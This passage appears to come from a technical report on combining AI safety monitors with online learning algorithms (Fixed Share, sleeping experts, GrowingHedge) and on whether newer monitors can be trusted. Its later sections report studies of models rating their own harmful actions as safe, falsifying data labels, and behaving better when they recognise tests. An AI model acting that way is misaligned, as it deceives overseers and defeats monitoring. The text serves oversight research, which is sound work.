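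A failure triggers an automatic rewrite of the judge's instructions. A person must approve the new version before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to switch back. The judge never failed during the five-week online test, so the automatic rewrite has been tested only offline. The weekly reviews still exposed problems, such as the judge accepting comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such problems recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines for both raters and judges.

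A monitoring team could adopt most of this routine but would need a different sample. In the running example, 300 random transcripts a week would include a seriously bad one about once every four months, so in most weeks the team could not calculate recall. The team would need to sample separately from transcripts flagged by both monitors, by A alone, by B alone and by neither, and add planted cases. The estimates remain valid if the team samples randomly within each group and weights each group by its size, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for a similar design.

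## Weighting monitors by their record: exponential weights and Fixed Share

With enough labels, a developer can run both A and B and average their scores, giving more weight to the monitor with the better record, instead of choosing one. The standard rule for setting the weights, exponential weights, works well when one monitor stays the best but badly when the best monitor changes, as it may whenever new agents arrive. A later rule, Fixed Share, corrects this problem with one extra step.

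### The standard rule and its guarantee

*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, every monitor scores a case, the system combines those scores into its own score, and then it learns the correct verdict. The system and each monitor then incur a loss. The set of monitors is fixed from the start, so monitors that join later need further rules.

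Suppose each score is the probability that a transcript is bad. A developer whose monitors give ratings from 1 to 10 must first convert the ratings to probabilities, separately for each monitor because the same rating may mean different things from different monitors. A common loss is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the correct verdict. A monitor that gives "bad" a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 if the transcript is bad and 1.61 if it is harmless.

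Exponential weights begins with equal weights that add up to 1. After each label, it changes the weight wᵢ of monitor i, whose loss was ℓᵢ, to

wᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ) / S

where S is the sum of wⱼe^(−ηℓⱼ) over all the monitors j. Dividing by S makes the weights add up to 1 again. The learning rate η determines how much each loss counts. As *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) explains, a smaller η gives more stable weights that respond more slowly to change. With the log loss and η = 1, this is Bayes' rule: multiply each weight by the probability that the monitor gave to the correct verdict, then rescale.

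With M monitors, the system's total loss exceeds that of the best single monitor by at most (ln M)/η. For two monitors under the log loss, this bound is 0.69, regardless of the number of cases.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, give a short proof. It requires the loss to be exp-concave, which means that e^(−η × loss) is at least as large for the averaged score as it is on average for the separate scores. The average for the separate scores is S, so if the system's own loss is ℓ, then e^(−ηℓ) ≥ S. The rule multiplies monitor i's weight by e^(−ηℓᵢ)/S. Since S is at most e^(−ηℓ), this factor is at least e^(η(ℓ − ℓᵢ)). Taking logarithms gives

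ℓ − ℓᵢ ≤ (increase in ln wᵢ) / η

Over all cases, the increases sum to the logarithm of the final weight minus that of the initial weight. The final weight is at most 1 and the initial weight was 1/M, so the total is at most (ln M)/η. The total is bounded because the system does worse than a monitor only when that monitor's weight is rising, and the weight cannot rise above 1.

### When the best monitor changes

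Suppose A does better than B by 0.1 per case for 500 labelled cases. With η = 1, the ratio of B's weight to A's falls to e^(−50), or about 2 in 10²². The developer then deploys a new kind of agent, on which B does better than A by 0.1 per case. B needs another 500 cases to match A's weight, and for nearly all of that time the system follows A.

The guarantee still holds. After 1,000 cases, A and B have the same total loss, and the system has done as well as either. But a developer who switched from A to B after case 500 would have a total loss 50 lower.

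In the running example, reviewers who open every alarm from A or B find 19 seriously bad transcripts a week. If the monitors differ mainly on those transcripts, collecting 500 of them takes about half a year.

*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) attributes the slow recovery to multiplying the weights, not to a loose proof. Recovery can even be impossible, because a monitor that gives a bad case a probability of zero has an infinite log loss, so its weight drops to zero and stays there. GPT-4 Turbo gave a bad run a score of zero in METR's tests.

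### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compared the system with the best sequence of experts instead of the best single one. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, first updates the weights as before. Every monitor then puts a fraction α of its weight into a pool, and the algorithm divides the pool equally. If vᵢ is a monitor's weight after the first step, its new weight is

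(1 − α)vᵢ + α/M

No weight can now fall below α/M, which is 1% with two monitors and α at 2%. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) describes a version in which each monitor shares weight only with the others. With two monitors, that version gives the same result if each monitor gives 1% of its weight to the other.

At the floor, B has 1/99 of A's weight. If B then does better by 0.1 per case, the loss updates alone make the two weights equal after (ln 99)/0.1, or about 46, cases instead of 500.

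Fixed Share is faster than this because B keeps receiving weight from the pool. B's weight also never falls as low as 1% in this example. While B is worse by 0.1 per case, each loss update removes nearly a tenth of its weight and each sharing step adds almost 1 percentage point, so its weight settles at about 9.5%. From there, B takes 18 cases to reach equal weight.

Over T cases, the regret against any sequence of monitors with k switches is at most

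[(k + 1) ln M + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))] / η

The bound follows from treating every possible sequence of monitors as an expert. These sequences are too many to track individually, since two monitors and 1,000 cases give over 330 million even with at most three switches. Fixed Share stores only M weights but gives the same combined scores as exponential weights over all the sequences. Mourtada and Maillard show that this holds if the initial weight of a sequence is a product, with a factor of 1/M for its first monitor, α/M for each switch, and at least 1 − α for each case without a switch. By the earlier proof, the regret against an expert with initial weight p is at most ln(1/p)/η, and substituting the product for p gives the bound.

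For the 1,000 cases above, with one switch and α at 2%, the bound is 25.5. Exponential weights finished 50 behind the same sequence.

### Four cases by hand

Suppose B's weight has fallen to 1% when the new agents arrive, and α is 2%. The scores below are invented, and they differ between monitors by much more than 0.1 per case.

| Case | Correct verdict | A's score | B's score | Combined score | B's weight after the loss update | B's weight after sharing |
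|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 2 | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | Bad | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| 4 | Bad | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 57.6% | 57.4% |

In case 1, the loss update multiplies A's weight by 0.20 and B's by 0.80, giving 0.198 and 0.008. After rescaling, B has 3.9% of the total weight. Sharing keeps 98% of that and adds 1 percentage point. B does worse than A in case 2 and loses a little weight, then gains a lot in case 3 because A was confident and wrong. By case 4, B has the larger weight, so sharing reduces it slightly.

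The system's total loss is 4.40, compared with 5.22 for A and 0.79 for B. Most of the gap to B comes from cases 1 and 3, when B still had little weight. B gave the bad transcript in case 3 a probability of 90%, but the combined score was only 0.14, too low to raise an alarm at any ordinary threshold. Without sharing, the ratio of B's weight to A's would have started at e^(−50), and these four cases would have raised it only to about 10⁻²⁰.

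### Choosing α

The bound is smallest when α is k/(T − 1), the actual frequency of switches. In the example, this α is about 0.1%, and it lowers the bound from 25.5 to 9.3. According to Mourtada and Maillard, this bound is close to the best that any method could guarantee by tracking every sequence with at most k switches.

The developer doesn't know k in advance. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) shows that a badly chosen α can increase the loss in proportion to the number of cases. Setting α = 0 gives exponential weights, while α = 1 resets the weights after every case, so the system learns nothing.

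Setting α too low is much safer than setting it too high. In the example, an α 100 times too high, at 10%, gives a bound of 109, more than twice the loss from staying with A. An α 100 times too low, at 0.001%, gives a bound of only 12.9. Recovery time also grows only slowly as the floor is lowered, because it depends on the floor's logarithm. With an explicit floor of 0.01% instead of 1%, B would need 92 cases to draw level instead of 46.

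The developer can also avoid choosing α. Mourtada and Maillard analyse a version in which α is 1/t at case t, so sharing gradually declines. Its bound in the example is 14.5, and it does not require knowing the number of switches or cases. Koolen and de Rooij describe methods that learn the switching rate from the data, and *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* uses a trained model to choose how much weight to share and where it goes. Lu and Zhang's "parameter-free" algorithm sets its own learning rate, but its formulas still contain the number of switches and the number of cases.

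Even a well-tuned α does not help if the best monitor changes too often. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, ran simulations with 20,000 experts. When the best expert changed every 200 rounds, exponential weights stayed with the first one, while Fixed Share recovered after each change. They had set α using the true number of changes, which no developer would know. In another simulation, one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and a second for 50. Fixed Share did worse than exponential weights because the 50 rounds ended before the second expert could gain enough weight.

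A more successful variant divides the pool according to past weights, so an expert that did well for a period keeps more weight than one that has never done well. This could suit a developer that sometimes returns to older agents, on which an older monitor had the better record.

### A floor instead of a pool

Another way to keep a monitor from losing nearly all its weight is to set a minimum weight directly. This can be done with mirror descent, a general method for learning from a stream of losses. After each case, mirror descent picks the weights that minimise η times the average loss on that case plus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. If the penalty is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two sets of weights differ, the result is exponential weights. To set the minimum, mirror descent uses the same penalty but chooses only among weights of at least α/M.

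*Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) analyses both versions together and finds that their regret bounds are almost the same, but the two can still behave differently. With a floor of 1%, mirror descent would hold B at 1% while it was the worse monitor, and B would then need the full 46 cases to recover. Fixed Share would leave B at 9.5%, and B would need 18 cases. A developer that wants to limit the influence of weak monitors therefore has reason to prefer the floor.

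The same analysis covers adaptive regret, the largest regret over any stretch of a given length. For two monitors with losses between 0 and 1, a suitably tuned Fixed Share has a regret of at most about 66 over any 1,000 consecutive cases. A developer might care more about this bound than about one on the year's total regret, because it also applies to the weeks just after a new agent arrives.

### What the guarantee assumes

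These bounds hold for every possible sequence of scores and verdicts, so they don't assume that the cases are random or that the future resembles the past. They still depend on the loss, the labels and the comparison.

The bound of (ln M)/η requires an exp-concave loss, such as the log loss or the squared error with η up to ½. The earlier losses of 1 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm are not exp-concave if the system's loss is the weighted average of the monitors' losses. For bounded losses of this kind, György and colleagues give a bound of √(T ln M), which is 263 for a week of 100,000 transcripts, again far above the monitors' own losses.

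Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tighten the bound for cases in which the best sequence has a small loss. For a year of traffic with one switch from A to B, the bound falls from about 9,250 to roughly 200. But switching to B at mid-year would save only 52 compared with keeping A, so even the tighter bound doesn't guarantee any benefit.

Bounded losses also limit how much a catastrophe can count. If the developer gives a catastrophic miss a loss of 1 and an ordinary miss 0.001, a regret of 1 could mean one catastrophe or 1,000 ordinary misses, and the regret bound is the same for both.

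The system must also receive each case's label before it scores the next case. If some labels are missing, losses can be estimated from random audits, but the estimates are much noisier. Late labels require a different algorithm. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) combines forecasts with a delayed variant of Fixed Share because standard versions assume that the outcome arrives immediately.

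Finally, regret compares only the losses that the system observed, and these can be wrong. If a reviewer labels a bad transcript harmless, the algorithm takes weight away from the monitor that was right. Errors that all the monitors share still cancel out of the comparison.

### What α means in oversight

In effect, α is the developer's estimate of how often a different monitor will become the best. If the developer expects one change a quarter and reviewers label about 1,000 cases a week, α should be about 1 in 13,000. With two monitors, each one's weight would then have a floor of about 0.004%, which is low enough that a weak monitor would have almost no influence but still far above e^(−50).

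A higher α speeds up recovery but permanently gives more influence to monitors that the developer knows are worse. A monitor with weight w can move the combined score by at most w, which may be enough to change whether the alarm goes off. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.70, and A gives a bad transcript 0.75 while B gives it zero. If B has a weight of 1%, the combined score is 0.74 and the alarm goes off, but at 9.5% the score is 0.68 and it doesn't.

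Keeping many old monitors makes this worse. If there were ten monitors, with α still at 2%, and nine were each worse than the best by 0.1 per case, those nine would together hold about 18% of the weight.

Koolen and de Rooij allow any fixed division of the pool, so the developer can give a smaller part to a monitor it would be reluctant to rely on. Under the log loss, giving B 1% of the pool instead of half raises the bound for a later switch to B by only ln 50, or 3.9.

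The algorithm weights monitors only by their records, so a monitor that struggled with unfamiliar agents gets the same share as one that was lenient on purpose, if their records are equally poor. If the developer suspects deliberate leniency, it may want to set that monitor's share to zero. The monitor should then return only if the developer decides to readmit it.

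## Adding new monitors to the pool: sleeping experts and growing pools

Fixed Share needs a complete list of monitors at the start, but new models keep arriving. By the time B comes out, A's weight may depend on its losses on 10,000 labelled cases. B has no record yet, so the developer must choose its starting weight.

Two simple ways of handling B's missing record fail badly. Suppose the developer uses the squared loss, which is the square of the gap between a monitor's score and the verdict (1 for bad, 0 for harmless), with a learning rate η of ½, and A's total loss so far is 400. If the developer assigns B a loss of zero for the cases before it arrived, B starts with e^200 times A's weight and dominates the pool before it has scored any cases. If the developer assigns B a loss of 1 for each of those cases, B starts with e^(−4,800) times A's weight, which is too little to ever influence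 the pool.

### Experts that sleep

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) studied pools in which an expert need not predict in every round. An expert is awake in the rounds when it predicts and asleep in the others. One of their examples is sorting news articles by topic, with a separate expert for each word that is awake only when the word appears. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 words, nearly all the experts are asleep at any time.

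Blum had proposed this setting in 1997, with a guarantee that assumed some experts never make a mistake and at least one of them is awake in every round. No monitor is infallible, so that guarantee would be of little use here. Freund and colleagues didn't need that assumption. Under the log loss, their method updates the weights of the awake experts as if they were the whole pool, keeps their combined weight the same, and doesn't change the sleeping experts' weights.

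Suppose A has 60% of the weight, a third monitor C has 20%, and B has 20% but is asleep. A gives a transcript a 0.30 probability of being bad and C gives it 0.70. The combined score is (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) / 0.8, or 0.40. If the transcript turns out to be bad, A's weight falls to 45%, C's rises to 35%, and B's stays at 20%.

Regret against a sleeping expert counts only the rounds in which it was awake. Suppose the system's total loss over a quarter is 40, and B joined at the start of the last month, during which the system lost 9 and B lost 7. The regret against B is 2, because the 31 units the system lost before B joined don't count.

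A monitor that refuses to score a transcript can count as asleep too. But the monitor then incurs no loss for refusing, so one that refuses the hardest transcripts and does well on the easy ones will gain weight.

Sleeping can also make better use of monitors that are poor on average. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, combined temperature forecasts for the French weather service, some of them deliberately biased low or high. Ordinary weighting soon gave the biased forecasts almost no weight, although they were often the only ones to predict extreme temperatures well. Pfitzner and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when each biased forecast would help, and woke it only then. This reduced the average error and the number of large errors.

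A monitor that exaggerates most things but is good at spotting leaked passwords could be useful in the same way, if the developer woke it only for transcripts that involve passwords. The hard part is learning when to wake it, because most transcripts never get a label, whereas every temperature forecast eventually gets checked against a thermometer.

### The abstention trick

Most weighting algorithms need a score from every expert in every round. The abstention trick fills in the missing scores by giving each sleeping expert the combined score of the whole pool. That combined score depends in turn on the filled-in scores, and the only consistent value is the weighted average of the awake experts' scores. In the example with A, B and C, B gets a score of 0.40, and the weighted average of all three is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.40.

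A sleeping expert therefore has the same loss as the system in every round it misses, so those rounds add nothing to the regret against it. The usual regret bound of (ln N)/η for N experts then applies to the rounds when the expert was awake. Under the log loss with η = 1, the trick gives the same weights as the rule of Freund and colleagues.

Mourtada and Maillard credit the trick to Chernov and Vovk's *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), which reached the same bound through a more general problem where each expert has its own loss function, used to score both the expert and the system. An expert is asleep in a round when its loss function gives both a loss of zero. The same approach lets a developer who can't choose between the log loss and the squared loss use both, adding only ln 2, or about 0.7, to the regret bound for the log loss and half that for the squared loss.

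With the abstention trick, a new monitor B starts with the pool's past loss. If A was the only monitor before B arrived, B starts with A's loss of 400. This avoids both e^200 and e^(−4,800), but the developer still has one choice to make.

### Entry weights

The bound of (ln N)/η assumes that the developer knows in advance how many monitors will ever join. Mourtada and Maillard's algorithm GrowingHedge removes this assumption. When a monitor arrives, the developer picks any positive number π as its entry weight, and the algorithm gives it a weight of

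πe^(−ηL)

where L is the system's total loss so far. From then on, the algorithm updates the weight in the usual way. From the monitor's arrival to the end of the period, the regret against it is at most

(1/η) ln(Π/π)

where Π is the sum of the entry weights of all the monitors that have arrived by the end.

One option is to make π smaller for later arrivals. If m monitors enter together at round τ, each can get an entry weight of 1/(mτ). The entry weights then add up to at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T over T rounds, which is less than 1 + ln T. The bound becomes

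(1/η)[ln m + ln τ + ln(1 + ln T)]

It hardly depends on T, and it stays the same however many monitors arrive later.

With the squared loss and η = ½, the bound for a single monitor added at round 10,000 of 20,000 is 2 × (9.21 + 2.39), or about 23. That is about 0.002 a round over the 10,000 rounds after it arrives. For a monitor added at round 100 of 300, the bound is about 13, or 0.065 a round, which is too loose to choose between monitors with similar losses.

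Even a bound of 0.002 a round may be too loose for monitoring. Each round is one labelled case. In the running example, reviewers who open every alarm from A or B label about 1,600 transcripts a week, so 10,000 rounds take about six weeks. B catches two more bad transcripts a week than A does, with the same number of false alarms. If a monitor scores a bad transcript 0.8 when it catches it and 0.2 when it misses it, each extra catch reduces the squared loss by 0.6. B's lead over A is therefore 1.2 a week, or about 7 in six weeks. This is less than the total bound of 23, so the system could meet the bound without gaining anything from B in that time.

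Most of this looseness comes from the entry weight. The formula makes B's entry weight 1/10,000 because it allows for a new monitor in every round, while real ones arrive every week or two at most. Mourtada and Maillard point out that the algorithm can count arrival dates instead of rounds. B's is the second arrival date, so its entry weight would be ½. The developer could also give every monitor an entry weight of 1. If A and B are the only monitors, the general bound gives these results:

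| B's entry weight | B's share on arrival | Maximum regret against B | Maximum regret against A | Weeks until B's weight equals A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| ½ | 33% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.01% | 18.4 | 0.0002 | 15 |

The last column assumes that B gains 1.2 on A every week. With the smallest entry weight, a useless B can do almost no harm, but a good B has to wait 15 weeks, and several more models may arrive in that time. An entry weight of 1 gives the best guarantee if B is good, but it puts half the weight on a monitor with no track record.

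Even the larger entry weights seem to do little harm when measured in squared loss. If B turns out to be worthless, an entry weight of 1 adds at most 1.4 to the loss from keeping A alone, which is about the loss from two missed transcripts. But squared loss counts a catastrophic miss the same as any other, which is a good reason to prefer a smaller entry weight or to limit the effect of B's score.

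An entry weight of 1 also becomes less attractive as models accumulate. The bound against each monitor is then 2 ln M, where M is the number of monitors that have ever joined, so it rises from 1.4 with two monitors to 7.8 with 50. If a company releases many similar models, they would also hold a large share of the weight. If five versions of one model and a single rival have equal weights, the five hold 83% of the total, although they may make nearly the same mistakes. The developer can avoid this by dividing one entry weight among the versions.

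GrowingHedge lets the developer choose a monitor's entry weight π on the day it arrives, so the choice can depend on test results. If B does well on 200 planted cases, the developer could give it an entry weight of 1, and if it does badly, 1/100. The guarantee holds either way. If B does badly on the planted cases but is actually good, the lower entry weight adds 2 ln 100, or about 9, to the bound, apart from a small change in Π.

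Weighted averaging works with the squared loss only for η up to ½, but Chernov and Vovk note that a more elaborate rule for combining the scores allows an η of 2. That would cut the bound from 23 to about 6 and the wait from 15 weeks to about 4.

### When an older monitor becomes the best

GrowingHedge does well compared with a developer who switches to new monitors only on the day they arrive. Like exponential weights, it adapts slowly if a monitor becomes the best later. Suppose B joins at label 10,000 with an entry weight of 1 and does worse than A by 0.01 per case for 5,000 cases. Then the developer deploys a new kind of agent, on which B does better than A by the same margin. By then B has only e^(−25) of A's weight, and it takes another 5,000 cases to catch up.

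Fixed Share solves this problem for a fixed pool, but it doesn't combine well with the abstention trick. Its sharing step would give weight to every monitor that might join later, so the algorithm would have to store an unknown and perhaps infinite number of weights.

Mourtada and Maillard's alternative is the muting trick, which gives a monitor zero weight until it arrives. Like Fixed Share, it treats sequences of monitors as experts, but it excludes any sequence that uses a monitor before its release. When monitor B arrives with an entry weight of π, it gets π/Π of the total weight, where Π is the sum of the entry weights of all monitors released so far, including B. The other monitors' weights shrink in proportion. If A has 70% of the weight and C has 30%, and all three entry weights are 1, B gets 33%, A falls to 47% and C falls to 20%.

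Their algorithm GrowingMarkovHedge adds Fixed Share's sharing step but divides the shared weight among the monitors present in proportion to their entry weights. The developer again doesn't need to choose α if it is set to 1/t at case t.

In the example, this keeps B's weight at about 1/30,000 or more when the new agents arrive. B then catches up with A within about 2,100 cases instead of 5,000. Over 20,000 cases, the algorithm's regret is at most 42 against a developer who used A until label 15,000 and B afterwards. That switch lowers the loss by 50 compared with keeping A throughout, so the algorithm is guaranteed to improve on keeping A by only 8.

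A third algorithm is for pools where the best monitor keeps changing but is always one of the same few. It splits each monitor's weight between an awake copy and a sleeping copy. A monitor that stops being the best can keep weight in its sleeping copy and recover it later.

Mourtada and Maillard think this refinement is particularly relevant to growing pools, because they become large. The pool of monitors would probably have to be much larger for the refinement to help. With 50 monitors, a switch back to an older one at label 15,000 adds about 27 to the regret bound of GrowingMarkovHedge and about 38 to that of the sleeping version. The sleeping version has the advantage only when there are more monitors than labelled cases so far. It might still do better in practice, but the bounds give no reason to expect that.

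### New monitors on a schedule

*Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier method for forecasting series such as economic growth, in which old patterns can stop being useful. The method adds a new forecasting model after every fixed number of steps and fits it only to recent data, so the oldest model learns from the whole series and the newest only from the latest stretch. A version of Fixed Share combines the models, and each new one starts with a share of α/q, where q is the number of models in the pool.

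They tested this on 252 quarters of American GDP growth, adding a model every four years and allowing for 15 switches. The combined forecast did almost as well as a more complex standard model, even though that model used a trend fitted to the entire series, including later data. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. With these settings and losses between 0 and 1, it limits regret only to about 111, or 0.44 a quarter.

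The method has two weaknesses for monitoring. Unlike GrowingMarkovHedge, it needs the number of cases and switches in advance to set α and the learning rate. It also fixes a new monitor's starting weight at α/q, which is tiny if switches are rare. With α at 1/10,000 and two monitors, B would start with 0.005% of the weight. Shalizi and colleagues left open whether a different starting weight would work better.

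The new forecasting models are better suited to recent data because the researchers fitted them to it. A new AI model used as a monitor comes from a company that may never have seen the developer's transcripts, so its arrival date is much weaker evidence of whether it suits the current agents.

### Descendants of an existing monitor

Some new monitors are closely related to one already in the pool, for example a version of A with extra training. That version could inherit A's record. *Regret Minimization for Branching Experts* (Gofer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2013) studies pools in which each new expert branches off from an existing one. The new expert starts with a total loss equal or close to its parent's, as *Online Learning with Stochastically Partitioning Experts* (Datta, Champati and Moharir, 2024) explains.

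In the worst case, this makes the problem much harder. With losses between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds rises from the order of √(T ln N) for a fixed pool of N experts to the order of √(TN) for branching experts, and no algorithm can improve on the latter in general. For 20,000 rounds and 50 experts, these are about 280 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

An example from Datta and colleagues shows why. An expert that has never made a mistake splits into two identical copies, and a coin toss decides which copy is wrong in the next round. The copy that was right then splits in the same way, and the process repeats. One expert always has a perfect record, counting what it inherited, but the system has no way to predict which copy will be right, so it loses at least ½ per round on average.

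Ordinary releases are unlikely to be this perverse. *Lifelong Learning with Branching Experts* (Wu, Hong and Lu, 2021) reports that branching makes the problem no harder when the losses come from a stable random process. Gofer and colleagues also have a bound that depends only on how many experts were ever in the lead. If a company releases 30 variants of a model and only three of them ever have the best total record, the other 27 don't affect that bound.

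Still, belonging to the same model family is a poor reason to start B with A's record, since Mistral-Small 3.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were both worse judges than their predecessors. The abstention trick also starts B with a past loss that did not come from its own judgments. The developer can offset this with a small entry weight, however, and the comparison with B begins only when B arrives.

### Routers that take in new models

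Companies that serve language models must similarly decide which model should answer each query. Two recent systems do this as new models arrive.

In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) built a router that learns which model gives the best answers within a budget. After the router had learned to choose among three models, Taberner-Miller added Gemini 2.5 Flash without any data on its past performance. The router sent the new model 20 queries unconditionally, then chose whichever model had the best combination of estimated quality, uncertainty and cost, with uncertainty counting in a model's favour.

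When the newcomer was good and cheap, the router began sending it a steady share of the traffic within about 142 queries in all 80 runs. That share was about 4% on tight budgets and 10% on loose ones. When the newcomer was cheap but bad, the router rejected it in every run. When it was good but expensive, the router limited its use on tight budgets.

The router can also respond when a model gets worse without notice. When Taberner-Miller cut Mistral-Large's quality by about 18% and left its price unchanged, the model's share of queries fell from 71% to 50% on a moderate budget. The router reacts quickly because it multiplies the weight of past evidence by 0.997 after each query, so old results gradually count for less.

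*Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) adds a limit on how many models can run at once. Its system, StageRoute, picks a set of models at the start of each stage and keeps that set until the next stage. Adding a new model may therefore mean dropping a reliable one for a whole stage. StageRoute chooses by assuming that each model has the highest quality and lowest cost still plausible for it, which tends to favor untested models.

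The regret bound for StageRoute has one part for learning which of the running models is best and another that Li and Li call the "model-discovery bottleneck". With N models arriving over T queries, M places and K stages, the second part is proportional to NT/(MK). Doubling M or K halves it but increases the first part. Li and Li recommend about T^(1/3) stages. They tested StageRoute on 36,497 queries, for which this rule gives 33 stages of about 1,100 queries each. Of the stage lengths they tried, 1,000 queries had the lowest regret.

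A monitoring team can also use only a limited number of monitors at once. If it has room for two and reconsiders them only once a quarter, it will miss good models for the same reason. But the team can't adapt as quickly as these routers, which receive a reward for every query they route.

In Taberner-Miller's tests, the reward came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had graded all the answers in advance. Li and Li used stored benchmark scores. The equivalent for monitoring would be a trusted verdict on every transcript, and a developer who had those verdicts would have little need for monitors.

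In the running example, one transcript in 5,000 is seriously bad. A trial of 20 random transcripts would almost certainly contain no bad ones, and a trial of 142 would contain 0.03 on average. Forgetting at ParetoBandit's rate would be far too fast, because by the time the next bad transcript arrived, the evidence from the last one would have only about 3 ten-millionths of its original weight.

If a language model supplied the missing verdicts, the developer would still have to decide whether to trust that model's judgement of A and B. The optimism of these routers is also riskier in monitoring. When a router tries a bad model, some users get a poor answer, but the low reward soon reveals the problem. If a developer replaces A with a bad B for a trial, a harmful transcript may get through without producing any signal.

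Monitoring has one advantage over routing: A and B can both score the same transcript, so a single label provides a loss for each. The developer can therefore gather evidence about B from every case that reviewers label, while A continues to raise the alarms. A router usually gets feedback only on the model it chose, because sending every query to every model would cost too much.

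## Whether a more capable monitor can be trusted

A monitor can fail to flag a bad transcript because it doesn't detect what happened, or because it does and doesn't report it. The weighting rules can't distinguish these two failures. The difference matters to a developer choosing between A and B, because a more capable model will usually detect more but may not report everything it detects.

A monitor that notices a violation but gives it a low score isn't necessarily being dishonest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably gave the unauthorised pipeline run a 2 because it judges severity differently from the other models. A monitor is untrustworthy if its score depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as whose work it is reading, whether the case is a test, or whether anyone will check the answer. Researchers can test for this by changing one of those things, keeping the rest of the case the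 same, and seeing whether the score changes.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this kind of experiment on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated the same actions in different settings. In one, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In another, the action appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

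Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. One experiment used code patches that had passed or failed software tests. When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When it rated a patch in the same response where it wrote it, the AUC fell to 0.89, so a failing patch outranked a passing one in about 11 pairs out of 100 instead of 1. Most of the increase in ratings was for failing patches.

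The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, comments hidden in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch, and the model was five times as likely to approve that patch when it appeared as its own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the effect.

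The bias came from the patch's place in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the patch, and was much weaker, and often absent, when another model or a person had. Developers can easily miss this because they usually test monitors on a fixed set of transcripts from other sources. On a fixed set of patches, the formats that produced the bias still had an AUC of 0.99.

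An offline monitor normally reads the transcript in a fresh conversation, which largely avoids the problem. A developer may still be tempted to ask the agent a follow-up question about its own work, because this is simple and can reuse the agent's earlier computation. Khullar and colleagues advise against relying on fixed test sets in that case.

B is at greater risk of leniency than A because it is more likely to review its own work. A developer that likes a new model enough to monitor with it will probably also use it as an agent. The experiment does not show that newer models are more lenient than older ones.

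There is less evidence about leniency towards sibling models. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in which models acting as judges favoured answers from their own family. This preference can be justified, since a strong family may write better answers. A monitor from the agent's family could also miss violations without favouring the agent. Apollo Research found that related monitors make similar errors, so a monitor may consider an action acceptable for the same reason the agent did.

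Khullar and colleagues compare their results to collusion, although they think the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. B could therefore fail to report something it sees even if it isn't scheming, so one case of leniency would not establish that it is a schemer.

### Models that recognise tests

A planted case measures trustworthiness only if the monitor treats it like a real one. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Models therefore seem to behave well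 in tests partly because they know they are being tested.

In September 2026, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and concluded that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. On a test that closely resembles a monitor's work, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for the work.

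These figures describe models working as agents. A monitor reading a planted transcript might detect the test from different clues, such as signs that an AI editor wrote part of the transcript or a violation more blatant than real ones usually are. Monitors could recognise tests more or less often than agents do, so a developer should measure B's rate instead of using Astra's.

Measuring how often a monitor recognises a test will probably get harder. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised one. If A and B both mention tests in 2% of planted cases, the figure is more reassuring for A, the less capable model, because B may be concealing more.

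### Learning what graders reward

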